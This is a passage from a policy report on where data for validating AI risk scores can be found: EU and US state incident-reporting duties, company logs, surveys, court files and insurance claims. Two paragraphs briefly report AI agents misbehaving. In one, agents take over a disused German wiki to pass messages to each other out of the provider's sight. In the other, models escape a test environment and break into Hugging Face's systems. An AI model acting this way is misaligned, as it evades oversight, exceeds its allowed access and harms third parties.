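| EU AI Act reports | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | What the provider notices and considers serious |
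| California's SB 53 reports | State officials, and other authorities with whom they share them | The same, for frontier developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act reports | State officials | The same, for large frontier developers only |
| Company logs | The company and anyone it admits | What its monitoring detects, and which companies cooperate |
| Surveys | The researchers | Who answers, what they remember and whether they knew AI was involved |
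| Court files | Mostly the public | Which victims can sue, and which cases settle |
| Insurance claims | Insurers and their customers | Which firms have cover, and which losses it includes |

### Which EU duties apply now

Incident reports on high-risk systems under Article 73 of the AI Act could eventually be a rich source, but there are probably few for now. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the Act's amended timetable, does not list Article 73 among the provisions that start late, so the reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, listed incident reporting among the duties that the amendments would postpone.

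Once the rules apply, the AI Office will receive reports from the providers it alone supervises, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These providers include companies whose products run on their own general-purpose models. Researchers will have to obtain the other reports from national authorities, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that several countries have yet to appoint theirs.

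In its draft guidance, the European Commission interprets the reporting duty broadly. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, an indirect causal link is enough, so a provider would have to report an incorrect medical analysis that caused harm only after a doctor acted on it. The reports would therefore include cases that journalists rarely connect with AI. But the broad duty would not help the consumer agency much, because most customer-service chatbots are not high-risk under the Act.

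Since August 2025, a separate duty in Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to each other. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when. Outside researchers had found the agents' activity before OpenAI did, and a reporting duty cannot produce records of incidents that the provider misses.

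### What the American state laws will produce

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, notes that the public can also submit reports, and that officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, a list that does not include researchers. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from California's public records law.

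The office will publish an annual summary from 2027, but it will be anonymised (CalMatters, 2025). A validation study has to match each incident to a risk score, so a total without company or model names is almost useless for it.

The definition is also narrow. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that state law may not have required OpenAI to report this. Nobody was injured, and it is unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI as the statute defines it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable in Europe,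 where OpenAI did disclose it to regulators. A study validating a risk score for OpenAI's models could therefore find the incident in European regulators' records but not in California's.

New York and Illinois have both adopted California's definition. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Files from the three states will not provide independent lists for estimating missed incidents, because the same company will apply the same definition to each event in all three. The lists could overlap almost completely even if most incidents were missing from all of them.

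### Too few firms and too much secrecy

The laws that mandate incident reports cover few firms and keep most reports from the public, which limits the reports' use for validating scores. These limits nearly rule out using mandatory reports for the consumer agency's study. The state laws cover the companies that build frontier models, not the airlines and shops that use them, and wrongly denying a customer a refund does not count as a critical safety incident.

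The small number of firms matters less if the score is meant to rank frontier developers, since they are then the whole population of interest. But with six companies, the rank correlation between scores and incident rates would still have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderately good score would usually fail this test.

Researchers can partly work around the secrecy of incident records by having the regulator match them to the risk scores. They could send the regulator their locked scores, and it would return only the number of incidents and the total usage for each half of the ranking. This would work well for a regulator with hundreds of firms on file, but with only six, outsiders could often guess which company was responsible for the incidents.

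Confidentiality may also improve the data. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom combine learning from incidents with punishing companies for them, because people who fear fines do not volunteer information. Arnold and Llerena similarly point out that voluntary disclosure exposes open companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones. If a law required every report to be published by name, researchers might therefore get fewer and vaguer reports.

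Even a short confidential list of incidents can help assess how complete a public one is. If a regulator held 40 reports and found 12 of those incidents in the AI Incident Database, the database would have captured 30% of them. The figure would apply only to serious incidents that companies had noticed. Minor harms probably reach the press less often.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends collecting mandatory, voluntary and public reports under one standard, because each has gaps. This would also suit two-list estimation, since customers and companies notice different failures and a common format would make their reports easier to match.

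### Company logs

For the consumer agency, the best source would be the chatbots' own logs. They give the total number of conversations, and the team can read a random sample instead of waiting for complaints. If raters read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and found no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be 1 in 10,000, with no need to correct for how often people report harm. But the raters would have to recognise harm from the text, and the logs do not record what a customer did after following bad advice.

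*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists other useful material that public databases usually lack, including the agent's written reasoning and browser history. This material could help raters decide whether the AI caused a harm. Much of it is private, so companies may allow access only on their own premises or after removing personal details.

A company's own list of incidents is less reliable than a random sample. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that relied on its monitors could miss many of the incidents that people would report, and the companies with the least to hide may be the most willing to share their lists.

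Logs can also show how often people caught an error before it did harm. Srivastava and Sah give an invented example of a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month and makes an error in 3% of them. If 85% of the errors go through, about 25 cause harm each month, compared with 4 or 5 if human reviewers let only 15% through. Incident records would make the second system look much more accurate, although the model makes the same number of errors in both. A risk score for the model should therefore be the same for both systems, while a score for the whole service should differ. Testing the model's score requires data on the errors that reviewers caught.

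### Surveys, courts and insurers

Surveys can find harms that nobody reported, as the telephone calls to eye-drop patients in Peru did, but only if the harms are common. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a survey of 2,000 users would find 0.2 cases on average. Customers also may not know whether they dealt with a chatbot or a person. Surveys are therefore better for testing scores for frequent problems, such as wrong answers about refunds.

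Court files contain sworn evidence and sometimes internal company documents, so they are good for establishing what happened in a single incident. They are much worse for counting incidents, because few people sue over a small loss, many disputes end in a private settlement, and customer contracts may send others to arbitration, which leaves no public file. A lawsuit can also take years, so a two-year study would miss many harms that eventually reach a court.

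Insurance claims record what the insurer paid and often include some measure of the customer's business, so they can supply both severity and exposure. But if a policy has a $10,000 excess, the part of a loss that the customer bears, smaller losses won't appear in the claims. If high-scored companies have to accept a larger excess, they will make fewer claims for the same amount of harm. An insurer that already uses the risk score to set its terms would then be testing the score on data that the score had affected.
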